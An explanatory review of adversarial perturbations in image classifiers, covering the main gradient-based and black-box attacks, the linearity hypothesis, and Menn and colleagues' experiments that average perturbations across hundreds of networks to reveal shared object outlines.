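# The common structure of adversarial perturbations and what it says about their cause

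## What adversarial perturbations are and what they could have in common

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The standard target is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker can change the pixel values in a photograph of a taxi so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network labels it "ambulance". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported this effect in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied.

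A typical perturbation looks like coloured noise when enlarged enough for people to see. Researchers have asked for years whether many perturbations share a hidden structure. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, reported that recognisable shapes appear when the perturbations of many networks are averaged. A shared structure might show why networks are vulnerable, but whether it would depends a good deal on what "shared" means.

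### Classifiers, gradients and sizes

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. We call this list x. A classifier computes a score for each class from x and outputs the class with the highest score. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

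The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is another list of 150,528 numbers. Each is the rate at which the loss would rise if one pixel value increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, but an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture.

The network receives x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. The L2 size of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. A perturbation that moves every value by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, has an L-infinity size of 0.02 and an L2 size of about 7.8. Some attacks instead use L0, the number of changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the three measures matches human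 vision perfectly.

The current definition, used for example in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), limits the size of a perturbation δ to a budget ε under a chosen norm. An untargeted attack searches for any δ within the budget that changes the predicted class, while a targeted attack searches for one that produces a particular wrong class. The difference matters for interpreting the perturbation on a dataset such as ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, because an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

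### How the attacks compute a perturbation

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest of these, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss: δ = ε·sign(gradient).

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split this step into many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) recomputes the gradient after each small step and clips the result so that no value differs from the original by more than ε. For a targeted attack, the steps lower the loss of the desired class instead of raising the loss of the correct one. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the single step halved a network's accuracy even at the smallest ε they tried,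 and the iterated versions fooled the network more often with finer patterns. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that starts the same iteration from a random point within ε of the original, often repeating it from several such points. PGD is still the usual attack for testing robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, runs it for 20 steps, and Stevinson and colleagues run it for 50.

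DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is designed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. It treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the nearest decision boundary (the surface where the answer changes from one class to another) and steps to it. Because the network is not linear, the algorithm repeats this until the answer changes, then overshoots by two per cent. On ImageNet networks, its perturbations were roughly ten times smaller than those of the single sign step. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises the size of δ plus a constant times the amount by which the target class trails the leading class in the logits. A setting, κ, makes the attack continue until the target class leads by a chosen margin.

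Two other attacks don't use gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs only the network's output scores. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each at plus or minus ε, then tries square patches of uniform colour at random places and keeps each patch that reduces the correct class's lead. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes a single pixel by any amount. Its evolutionary search keeps 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, and combines them to produce new ones for up to 100 generations. The attack succeeded on 16 per cent of ImageNet test images with AlexNet, an older network, and on 23 to 35 per cent of the small images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, depending on the network.

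### Transfer and adversarial training

A perturbation computed from one model, the source model, often fools another, the test model. Szegedy and colleagues saw this transfer between networks with different numbers of layers and different starting weights, and even between networks that shared no training images. This is the earliest hint that perturbations have something in common, since a perturbation that exploits a flaw peculiar to one network probably wouldn't fool another.

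How well perturbations transfer between models depends on the attack, though. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) used the smallest perturbations that would fool the source model, and found less transfer between ImageNet networks than earlier work had found on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This is about what one would expect, since a perturbation that only just crosses the source model's boundary won't fool a test model whose boundary lies slightly further out. Carlini and Wagner raised κ when they wanted their perturbations to transfer. A low transfer rate may therefore be due as much to the small size of the perturbations as to a lack of common structure.

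Adversarial training, the main defence, trains the network on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, an inner search finds the δ that raises the loss most, and an outer search adjusts the weights to lower that worst loss. In the 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and its weights became more localised and easier to interpret. With PGD in the inner search, the best networks of 2017 kept 89 per cent accuracy on MNIST under attack but only 46 per cent on CIFAR-10. The perturbations of adversarially trained networks also look more meaningful to people, and any account of what perturbations contain has to be consistent with that.

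### Four senses of shared structure

The claim that adversarial perturbations have a common structure can mean several things. Different models, attacked on the same image, could yield similar perturbations. One model could yield similar perturbations for different images, as the existence of universal perturbations (single patterns that fool a model on most images) might suggest. Different attack algorithms could find similar perturbations for the same model and image. Or perturbations that push different images towards the same class, say "ambulance", could resemble one another.

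None of these implies the others. If every successful perturbation worked by faintly erasing the object in an image, all models would produce much the same perturbation for a given image of a taxi, but the perturbations for a taxi and a teapot would have nothing in common. Conversely, if one network had an unusual weakness, a single pattern could fool it on every image and be harmless to every other network.

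Each attack algorithm leaves its own marks on the perturbations it finds, so we should be wary of assuming that different attacks agree, though this is perhaps the kind of common structure people most readily take for granted. Perturbations from the Square Attack contain stripes and squares because the search tries only those shapes, although its inventors chose them partly because convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are especially sensitive to them. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a similar objection about "fooling images", which mean nothing to a person but which a network labels with confidence. Others had evolved such images with rich geometric patterns, and Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the patterns to the search procedure, since lightly altered random noise also fooled networks. A network can also be vulnerable to one attack but not another.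 *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network that falls to the usual attacks may withstand a one-pixel attack, and vice versa.

The same algorithm can find many different perturbations for the same image and model. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around one image. The final losses were nearly equal, but the perturbations were at angles close to 90 degrees to one another, about as far apart as random points within the budget. In 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated noise patterns (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) typically differs from zero by only about 0.003. A pair at 89 degrees has a cosine of 0.017, which is several times more overlap than chance would typically produce. Perturbations that look unrelated in pairs can therefore share a weak component, which is the reason to average or decompose many of them.

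Similar behaviour under attack is even weaker evidence. Durgule compared small networks trained adversarially at two budgets. During the attack, the loss rose along similar curves and successive gradients agreed to a similar degree, but the networks differed substantially in how often they withstood it.

### The linear case

A model simple enough to solve by hand shows how little common structure can mean. Let the classifier have two classes and a single score, w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight; it answers with one class when the score is above some threshold and with the other when it is below. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε, the largest possible change comes from giving each entry the full ε with the sign of its weight:

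δ = ε·sign(w), and the score changes by ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If a linear model scores a 224×224×3 image using weights with an average magnitude of 0.01, the magnitudes add up to about 1,505. Changing each pixel value by ε = 1/255, a single step in an 8-bit image, can therefore move the score by up to 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, they typically move the score by about 0.015, some 390 times less. The clean image would typically score around 2 or −2 if the signs of the weights were unrelated to the picture. An invisible change can therefore affect the score more than the picture does, because its small effects add up over so many pixels.

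The formula for δ does not contain the image x. Every input on one side of the threshold has the perturbation −ε·sign(w) and every input on the other side has +ε·sign(w), so the perturbations are identical across images up to sign. Averaging would recover this common pattern, but finding it would show only that the model is linear, not whether w encodes something sensible about the classes or an accident of the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case on handwritten 3s and 7s. Their linear classifier had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on clean digits and 99 per cent on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25, yet a person could not readily recognise the pattern that caused those errors as having to do with 3s and 7s.

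The linear model also provides a baseline for the other senses. The best perturbation under an L2 budget is proportional to w. It has the same signs as the L-infinity solution but different magnitudes, and for weights drawn from a bell curve the cosine between the two is about 0.8. Two attacks can agree that closely just because both follow the same gradient. With more than two classes, the best L2 perturbation for moving an image from class j to class t is proportional to the difference of their weights, w_t − w_j. Even if all the class weights have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, perturbations from different classes to t have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, because they all contain w_t. Resemblance among perturbations aimed at one class is therefore unsurprising, and only resemblance beyond such a baseline needs explaining.

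### Linearity as the cause

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that real networks are vulnerable for the same reason as the toy model: they are too linear. Researchers had previously speculated about extreme non-linearity and overfitting, but this was the first worked-out proposal of a single cause. Engineers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easy to train, and in a space of many dimensions this near-linearity is enough for tiny changes to add up.

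Several results supported this account. FGSM is the exact solution for a linear model, and it reliably fooled deep networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image further along the FGSM direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. Wrong answers seemed to fill broad regions that an image can reach by moving in many different directions, since δ need only have a positive dot product with the gradient. The errors also did not come from the quirks of individual networks, since an ensemble that averages the answers of twelve networks still got 91.1 per cent of the images wrong when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9 per cent when it targeted one member.

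Perturbations would then transfer if networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave two shallow networks perturbed digits that had fooled a deep one. When a linear softmax classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6 per cent of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from stored examples, the figure was 54.3 per cent. The gap supports the account, but linearity does not easily explain why a model meant to be non-linear agreed so often. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linearity explains a significant proportion of the shared errors.

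Later measurements counted against the strict linear view. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that a different linear formula applies in each small region of input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed exactly where the formula changes along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas on the strict linear view both ends should lie in one region. The gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250 per cent on average. Mądry and colleagues had already found successful perturbations with a negative dot product with the gradient, which would have lowered the loss in a linear model.

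Carlini and Wagner, on the other hand, had reported that the target class's logit rises "mostly linear[ly]" from the image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a gradient can change in thousands of coordinates while the slope along one line stays fairly steady. A correlation of 0.9 also allows the slope to vary considerably. For example, the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, though its slope climbs from 0 to 2. Both findings are consistent with a loose version of the account, in which scores climb steadily enough along certain directions for small changes to add up.

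Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that robustly trained networks are *more* linear around their test images, with up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance. This seems to contradict the claim that vulnerable networks are "too linear", but it is less of a problem for the arithmetic behind that claim. In the toy model, the perturbation changes the output by ε times the sum of the weight magnitudes, so a linear model with small weights is safe. Steepness causes the harm, and linearity lets it add up across pixels. However, this account does not explain why training on photographs produces steep directions or what patterns they contain. Researchers have since looked for the answer in the training data, the shape of the decision boundaries and the way networks store features.

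## Averaging the perturbations of many models

In 2022, Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations of the small images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 to bring out any weak component they might share. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a preprint, extended the method to ImageNet photographs. *Discovering and Analyzing Human-Recognizable Information Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, 2023), a master's thesis written in Chinese, describes the same experiments and adds several variations, including some in which the pattern came out poorly.

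### Two assumptions

Menn and colleagues argue that a network that learns to reproduce people's labels should rely at least partly on the same features people use. For example, people label a photograph "cock" because they see a crest and the outline of a bird. A perturbation that fools the network will probably alter those features, so it should contain traces of them.

Noise could hide these traces, because the gradient that most attacks follow varies erratically from pixel to pixel. Menn suggests that training leaves this noise in place because its dot product with an image is close to zero, so it hardly affects the network's output. The traces could also be incomplete. A network that recognises cars by their wheels needn't learn the shape of the roof, and an attack on it would leave the roof unchanged.

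Menn and colleagues therefore assume that the noise in one model's perturbation is independent of the noise in another's, and that each model captures only some of an object's features, with different models missing different ones. If both assumptions hold, averaging the perturbations will cancel the noise and combine the features that the models capture.

The independence assumption can't be entirely right. *Identifying Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2024) presents a system that reconstructs the perturbation from an adversarial image and then identifies the algorithm that produced it. Some of what looks like noise in a single perturbation is therefore a pattern specific to the attack, and averaging one attack's perturbations over many models could preserve that pattern.

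### The procedure

For each image x, the averaged perturbation is

V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

where m is the number of source models and n is the number of noisy copies of the image that each model receives. Nᵢⱼ is a fresh pattern of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and Vᵢ is the perturbation that the attack finds on model i. The noisy copies make up for a shortage of models, since a slightly different input yields a slightly different perturbation. Menn and colleagues took the idea from SmoothGrad, a method that makes a network's gradient easier to read by averaging it over noisy copies of the image.

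For ImageNet, Menn and colleagues downloaded 274 trained networks from a public library and set four aside as test models. They used 200 images, the first ten validation images from each of 20 classes, including great white shark, tree frog, ambulance and teapot. For each of the remaining 270 networks, they made ten noisy copies of every image and ran the attack separately on each copy, producing 2,700 perturbations per image. For comparison, they also computed ordinary perturbations from a single ResNet-50.

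The settings differed between datasets, and the 100 MNIST networks all had the same architecture and differed only in their starting weights.

| Dataset | Source models | Noisy copies per model | Noise level σ | Perturbations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66 | 100 (DeepFool: 20) | 0.05 (DeepFool: 0.1) | 6,600 (DeepFool: 1,320) |
| ImageNet | 270 | 10 | BIM: 0.02; CW and DeepFool: 0.05 | 2,700 |

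Menn chose these noise levels by experiment, as a compromise, because stronger noise gave clearer pictures but also changed the perturbations more. The noise was still not small compared with the perturbations, since noise with σ = 0.02 has about the same L2 size as the largest perturbation that BIM can make under the budget of 0.02 used here. Strictly speaking, V(x) is an average over many images near x. Menn also raised κ in the CW attack from the original 0 to 5, and the weight on fooling the network from 1 to 5, because this made the recognisable features stand out better.

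Noise can change a network's prediction before the attack begins. DeepFool would then stop at once, and an attack on the second-ranked class might target a different class than it would on the clean image. To prevent this, Menn and colleagues add a correction, f(x) − f(x + N), to the logits f of each noisy copy. At the start of the attack, the corrected logits exactly equal those of the clean image. As the perturbation grows, they are only approximately right, and the approximation relies on the network being nearly linear around the image. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements of changing gradients suggest the approximation is rough.

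Attack software normally clips the perturbed image so that its pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Menn and colleagues left this step out because clipping alone would make the perturbation resemble the image. A pixel already at 1 can only go down, so its clipped perturbation is zero or negative, and reversing the sign for display makes it bright, as in the photograph. When they did clip the perturbations for a picture of a lemon, the average had brighter colours and an outline closer to the real lemon's.

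For an untargeted attack, the average is displayed after being multiplied by −1, then shifted and scaled to match the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet photographs. For a targeted attack, the average is scaled up until its largest value is 0.5, then added to the photograph. BIM's budget is 0.02, so its average has to be scaled up at least 25 times.

### Masking

With untargeted attacks, the averages resembled a negative of the object in the photograph. A single network's perturbation for a shark looked like noise, but the average over 270 networks showed the shark's outline, and most people could name the object in these averages. Adding the perturbation subtracts a little of the object from the image, which weakens the features the network relies on and lowers the score of the correct class. Menn and colleagues call this effect masking.

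The averaged perturbations follow the particular object in each photograph. A linear classifier's perturbations would instead subtract the same template from every picture of a shark, whichever way the shark is facing.

The perturbation is also too small to mask an object by hiding it in the ordinary sense. If a shark is 0.4 brighter than the water around it, a perturbation with a budget of 0.02 can at most darken the shark by 0.02 and brighten the water by 0.02, which leaves a difference of 0.36. A light haze reduces contrast by as much, and it usually doesn't fool networks. The perturbation probably works through details to which the networks are unusually sensitive, or something other than the visible pattern contributes to its effect.

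On CIFAR-10, the averages for a car and a bird showed the whole shape, but those for a dog showed only its face. The averages for cats showed no recognisable shape, although the test networks usually labelled them "cat". Those networks also labelled random noise as "cat" or "bird", so that label is poor evidence that the averages contain a cat. On MNIST, the digits were already visible in the perturbations of a single network.

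Masking also appeared with attacks that don't use gradients. For the Square Attack, Menn and colleagues replaced the initial stripes with zeros so that the starting pattern could not influence the result, and ran the attack 100 times on each network. Each average took about 27,000 perturbations and five hours on a graphics card, and they made 40 averages. They let the one-pixel attack change three pixels and repeated it ten times per network. This took about 80 hours per image, so they stopped at ten images. Outlines of the objects emerged from both attacks, which is good evidence that masking does not depend on noise in the gradient or on how an attack follows the gradient.

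The results were uneven, however. Menn shows Square Attack averages in which a tree frog has no clear outline and only the head and fins of a shark stand out. Menn's explanation is that square patches are poorly suited to drawing complicated shapes, and that tracing an edge would take far more of them.

In other cases the perturbation covered the background and left the object mostly unchanged. Menn found this in the CW average for a daisy by setting all the weaker values to zero, which left the petals largely blank but not the surroundings. Menn guesses that raising the background's pixel values affects the network in much the same way as lowering the flower's. The usual display can't distinguish the two because it shifts the mean to match ImageNet's. Lowering only the flower by 0.01 and raising only the background by 0.01 give perturbations that differ by a constant, which the shift removes,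 so both would appear as the same picture of a daisy.

### Generation

With targeted attacks, some of the averages contained features of the target class, an effect Menn and colleagues call generation. When they attacked a photograph of a Siamese cat with "tiger" as the target, the averaged CW perturbation turned the fur and blue eyes orange and strengthened the stripes. A hen attacked with "cock" as the target gained a larger, redder crest, brighter feathers and a green patch below the head. The thesis also shows a curled-up slug that gained the spiral of a snail's shell.

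The effect was fainter than masking and did not appear in every image. Menn and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of similar classes, because the averages were inconclusive for distant pairs such as a car and a snake. They think the features cancel in distant pairs. A hen needs a crest to pass for a cock, so perturbations from different networks will add much the same feature, but there is no standard way to turn a car into a snake. This is plausible, but the average would also contain nothing recognisable if the individual perturbations had never contained any part of a snake. Sorting the perturbations into similar groups before averaging, or extracting several common directions instead of one, could distinguish between these explanations.

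The clearest case of generation comes from the 2022 experiments on digits. Menn and colleagues gave the networks an image of random noise and attacked it with a digit as the target. The result from one network was hard to make out, but the average over 100 networks was a recognisable digit. Since the noise contained no object to mask, the shape must have come from the networks. However, these were 100 copies of one architecture trained on one dataset, so they were much more likely to produce similar shapes for a 7 than 270 assorted networks are for a snake.

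The two effects can occur together. In an untargeted attack on an image of a 1, the average perturbation showed a blurred 4 with BIM and a clear 7 with CW. With only ten classes, the networks may well have moved towards the same wrong answer even though the attack didn't specify one.

### How a faint pattern comes to dominate an average

How much of a single perturbation does the visible shape account for? Suppose that every perturbation has length 1 and is the sum of a pattern s, which is the same for all models, and a remainder rᵢ, which is independent from one model to the next. Let s hold 1 per cent of the squared length, so that |s|² = 0.01 and |rᵢ|² = 0.99. Averaging over m models leaves s unchanged, but the remainders partly cancel, and the squared length of their average is about 0.99/m. With 270 models, the shared pattern's part of the average is

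0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/270) ≈ 0.73.

A pattern that makes up 1 per cent of each perturbation therefore makes up about 73 per cent of the average. With ten models it would make up 9 per cent, and with a hundred about half.

The average in this example is only 12 per cent as long as the perturbations that went into it, but the display stretches it to full contrast. Any two of the original perturbations would meet at an angle of 89.4 degrees and so seem unrelated. The clear outline of a shark shows that the models share something, but the shared part could still be a small fraction of any one perturbation.

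The average also doesn't show that every model has the pattern. It would be practically the same if s made up 16 per cent of the squared length of each perturbation from a quarter of the models and was absent from the rest. Menn and colleagues' second assumption leads to a similar ambiguity. If an object has ten equally strong parts and each model's perturbation contains three of them at random, the average shows the whole object at 30 per cent strength, although no single perturbation contains all of it.

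The calculation also assumes that the remainders are independent, but the 2,700 perturbations are not independent samples. The perturbations from ten noisy copies on one network share that network's peculiarities, which only averaging over other networks can remove. Related networks may also share peculiarities. Suppose the 270 models formed ten families of 27, and each family had its own pattern, which held 10 per cent of the squared length of its members' perturbations. Averaging over ten families would reduce this to 1 per cent, the same level as the pattern common to all the models. Each would then contribute about 43 per cent of the picture.

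The plain average also gives more weight to networks that need larger changes to be fooled. CW and DeepFool look for small perturbations, whose length depends on how hard the network is to fool, and the formula does not rescale them to a common length before averaging.

### Noise, checkerboards and halos

Averaging perturbations keeps whatever they have in common, which may not be a feature of the object. Menn showed this by attacking a single network on 1,000 noisy copies of one image, at increasing noise levels, and averaging the perturbations. The averages contained a regular checkerboard that repeated every pixel at σ = 0.1 and about every 30 pixels, or seven times across the image, at σ = 0.5.

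The checkerboard probably comes from the architecture. A convolutional network's filters overlap unevenly as they slide over an image, so they use some pixels more often than others, which enlarges the gradient at those pixels. The checkerboard's spacing fits this explanation, since many ImageNet networks reduce an image to a 7×7 grid before the final layer. Menn infers that strong noise reveals the influence of layers near the output and weak noise reveals the influence of layers near the input, but does not know why.

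Noise also removed detail. The average for a broom at σ = 0.05 had sharp, bristle-like lines, some of which did not follow the bristles in the photograph. At σ = 0.5, only the rough outline remained. The noise level therefore helps determine whether the result looks like an object or a texture, and a researcher who prefers recognisable objects will tend to prefer settings that suppress everything else.

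To test whether the added noise creates the objects, Menn and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment without it, averaging one perturbation from each of the 270 networks. The outlines remained but were fainter, as expected with a tenth as many perturbations, so the noise sharpens the pattern but doesn't produce it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the outline reflects what the networks have learned. The gradient depends on which units an image activates, so even an untrained network's gradient might contain some trace of the image's edges. Averages over untrained networks would show how strong that trace is, though an outline alone would not explain why the pattern so often opposes the object.

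Several features of the averages don't match the photographs. In the 2022 experiments, Menn and colleagues saw halos around the boundaries of cars and birds and could not explain them. A halo might arise if networks respond to the contrast between an object and its surroundings, since an attack would then gain by changing both sides of the edge. The BIM average for one bird had a longer tail than the bird itself. Some BIM and DeepFool averages contained background streaks unrelated to the image, and Menn and colleagues were puzzled that different networks produced similar streaks. Shared architectural features could be the reason, as with the checkerboards, because averaging over convolutional networks cannot remove patterns that convolution produces in all of them.

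The choice of attack also affects how clear the average is. For a panda, Menn found that the averaged CW perturbation had a clearer outline and less noise than the averaged gradient, and the same was widely true across the images. CW takes many steps and is designed to keep the perturbation small, which may remove changes that contribute little. But the CW and BIM averages for the same car had almost identical boundaries, and averages from different attacks were generally much more alike than single perturbations.

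### Accumulating over images instead of models

In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020), Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues had already obtained recognisable patterns from ordinary networks by keeping the network fixed and varying the images. They argued that a perturbation for one image can only reflect the peculiarities of that image, so they searched for a single perturbation that would make a network give the same target label, such as "nail", to a set of photographs.

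The image set consists of 256 random ImageNet photographs and a "seed" image. Each step of the search combines the gradient for the seed with the average gradient for 31 of the other photographs, giving the seed extra weight, and keeps the L2 size of the perturbation at or below 10. The search runs until the average probability of the target class reaches 0.8. To sharpen the perturbation, a filter passes it through the network's convolutional layers, finds the regions that cause a strong response, multiplies the perturbation by five there and sets it to zero elsewhere. The search and the filter alternate every 50 steps, for up to 300 steps.

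The finished patterns showed shapes that people could associate with the target, such as nails or centipedes, even when the set contained no photographs of the target class. Different seeds gave different versions of the same object. The method worked on VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, and networks not used in the search labelled the patterns as the target with high confidence. Jalwana and colleagues concluded that perturbations are primitive features of the target class, and that this weakens the argument that networks are misaligned with human perception.

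The common pattern is informative because it looks like a nail. One would expect some common pattern whenever the target is always the same, as in the linear case. The filter exaggerates the resemblance because it amplifies whatever the network already responds to strongly, but geometric shapes were emerging before the filter was first used.

These shapes belong to the target class, whereas Menn and colleagues' untargeted averages show the object already in the photograph. The results differ largely because the two methods hold different things constant. When a network has to classify 256 unrelated photographs as "nail", masking helps little because the photographs have no object in common to mask. When 270 networks can misclassify one photograph of a shark as anything else, the shark is the main thing their perturbations have in common.

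## Testing whether the averaged pattern causes the errors

The outline of a shark in an averaged perturbation may be what fools the networks, or it may only appear alongside the real cause. In 2022, Menn and colleagues called the recognisable content the "key conspirator" behind the errors. Across their two papers, they tested whether people and networks can name the object from the perturbation alone, how often the perturbation fools networks that did not contribute to it, whether its effect comes from the object or the background, and how closely different attacks agree.

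### Naming the object from the perturbation

For the test with people, Menn and colleagues randomly split the displayed BIM averages for all 200 ImageNet photographs into four sets of 50. Twelve people viewed each set and chose one of the 20 class names for every picture. After dropping the highest and lowest scores in each set, Menn and colleagues found a mean accuracy of 80.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The result may be slightly better than it looks, because Menn found that about 16 of the 200 original photographs were themselves hard to assign to a class.

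Testing people was expensive, so the participants saw averages from only one attack and no single-model perturbations. For the remaining comparisons, Menn and colleagues used VGG-16, one of their four test networks. They halved the displayed pictures' values, which helped the network classify them, and considered only its scores for the 20 classes. VGG-16 named the object in 56 per cent of the BIM averages and 38 per cent of both the CW and DeepFool averages. For perturbations computed from a single ResNet-50, the figures were 5.5, 4.5 and 5.0 per cent.

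The results on small images were similar but less consistent. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent, the four test networks' mean score on averaged perturbations was 63 per cent for BIM, 46 for CW and 21 for DeepFool, against 9 or 10 per cent on single-model perturbations. Menn and colleagues suspect that DeepFool does worse because it stops as soon as the source model makes a mistake. On MNIST, averaging raised the score from 18 to 57 per cent for BIM and from 17 to 68 for DeepFool, but not for CW, whose perturbations from one network already scored 46 per cent, against 44 for the average of 2,000.

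A classifier must assign a class even to an image that shows nothing, so it can be correct by accident. The test networks labelled 92.5 per cent of the shapeless CIFAR-10 averages for cats as "cat". To find out why, Menn and colleagues gave each network 100 images of Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the dataset. DenseNet labelled all 100 "cat" and ResNet labelled all 100 "bird". The other two networks labelled 77 and 95 of the images "cat" and the rest "bird". Menn and colleagues call this "the missing cat" and suggest that cats and birds vary so much in shape and posture that networks learn to recognise the other eight classes and put whatever is left over into one of these two.

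Menn later found the same behaviour in ImageNet networks. Of 1,000 noise images, BN-Inception labelled 99.3 per cent "chain mail", VGG-16 labelled 98.9 per cent "doormat" and ResNet-50 labelled 78.8 per cent "window screen". Menn notes that these objects have simple geometric forms. They also have fine, repetitive textures, so the networks may just be picking the class that looks most like noise.

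This confound doesn't explain the overall scores. Every class has the same number of images, so a network that gave one answer to everything would score exactly 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 5 per cent on the 20-class ImageNet test. The CIFAR-10 classes other than cats still averaged 63.0 per cent. The confound matters more for the single-model baseline. We would expect scores of 5 and 10 per cent if a network assigns noisy pictures to its default class, so these scores don't show that the perturbations contain no trace of the object. Perturbations of this kind must contain some trace, because their average does.

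Even a perfect score would not show what causes the errors. A perturbation could contain a shark that people easily recognize but that has no effect on any network, and fool networks through something else. The score is also weak evidence about masking, since people could probably name a shark from its negative about as easily as from the positive.

### Fooling networks that did not contribute to the average

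To compare perturbations of different sizes, Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each value in a perturbation V and gave every value the same magnitude:

V′ = ε·sign(V), with ε = 0.02.

Every perturbation then has the same L-infinity size and the same L2 size. The four test networks averaged 81.8 per cent accuracy on clean photographs and 82.0 per cent with random noise of ±0.02, so a change of this size does not lower accuracy unless it has the right pattern. The table shows the networks' accuracy on the perturbed photographs.

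| Perturbation and test network | BIM | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ResNet-50, tested on the three other networks | 63.3% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| From ResNet-50, tested on ResNet-50 itself | 0.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Average over 270 networks, tested on the three other networks | 13.2% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| Average over 270 networks, tested on ResNet-50 | 13.0% | 18.5% | 14.0% |

The averaged perturbations transfer far better than those of a single network, and the same was true on the smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.03, single-model BIM perturbations reduced the other networks' accuracy to 39 per cent, and averaged ones reduced it to 21 per cent. For CW, averaging lowered the accuracy from 59 to 12 per cent. On MNIST, the averaged perturbations left accuracy at 3 per cent or less. Menn and colleagues conclude that averaging preserves the essence of the perturbations, and the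 result shows that the part the models share is enough to fool a network.

It does not establish what that part consists of. Suppose again that a pattern common to all models holds 1 per cent of the squared length of each perturbation, and that the remainders are unrelated. Suppose also that each network responds linearly and that its own perturbation follows its gradient. For perturbations of equal length, the effect on a new network is then proportional to the cosine between the perturbation and that network's gradient:

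- its own perturbation: 1
- the average over 270 other networks: 0.01 / √(0.01 + 0.99/270) ≈ 0.086
- the perturbation of one other network: 0.01

The average is between eight and nine times as effective as a perturbation taken from one other network, and the network's own perturbation is nearly twelve times as effective as the average. This is the order in the table. The calculation does not depend on whether the common pattern looks like a recognizable object, such as a shark, or a texture that nobody can name.

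The ResNet-50 rows are a problem for the stronger claim of 2022. The single-model BIM perturbations fooled ResNet-50 on every photograph, although VGG-16 could name the object in only 5.5 per cent of those perturbations. With the averaged perturbations, in which people could name most of the objects, ResNet-50 still classified 13.0 per cent of the photographs correctly. A perturbation that is mostly specific to one model therefore fools that model at least as well as the shared pattern does. In the linear example, the common pattern contributes only 1 per cent of a perturbation's effect on its own network. Menn concedes in the thesis that when the attacker has access to the network, a perturbation may succeed without recognisable content if it matches the noise in that network's gradient.

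Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, had already found that an ImageNet network is most vulnerable to its own perturbations. When they limited the perturbations to sizes that people could barely see, a network's own perturbations left it with 10 to 20 per cent accuracy, whereas those from other architectures left it with 40 to 60 per cent even in the worst case. The results of Menn and colleagues include one exception, on CIFAR-10, where the averaged CW perturbations left ResNet-56 with 9 per cent accuracy and its own left it with 14 per cent. The sign step may explain this, since it discards the magnitudes that CW carefully chooses for each pixel.

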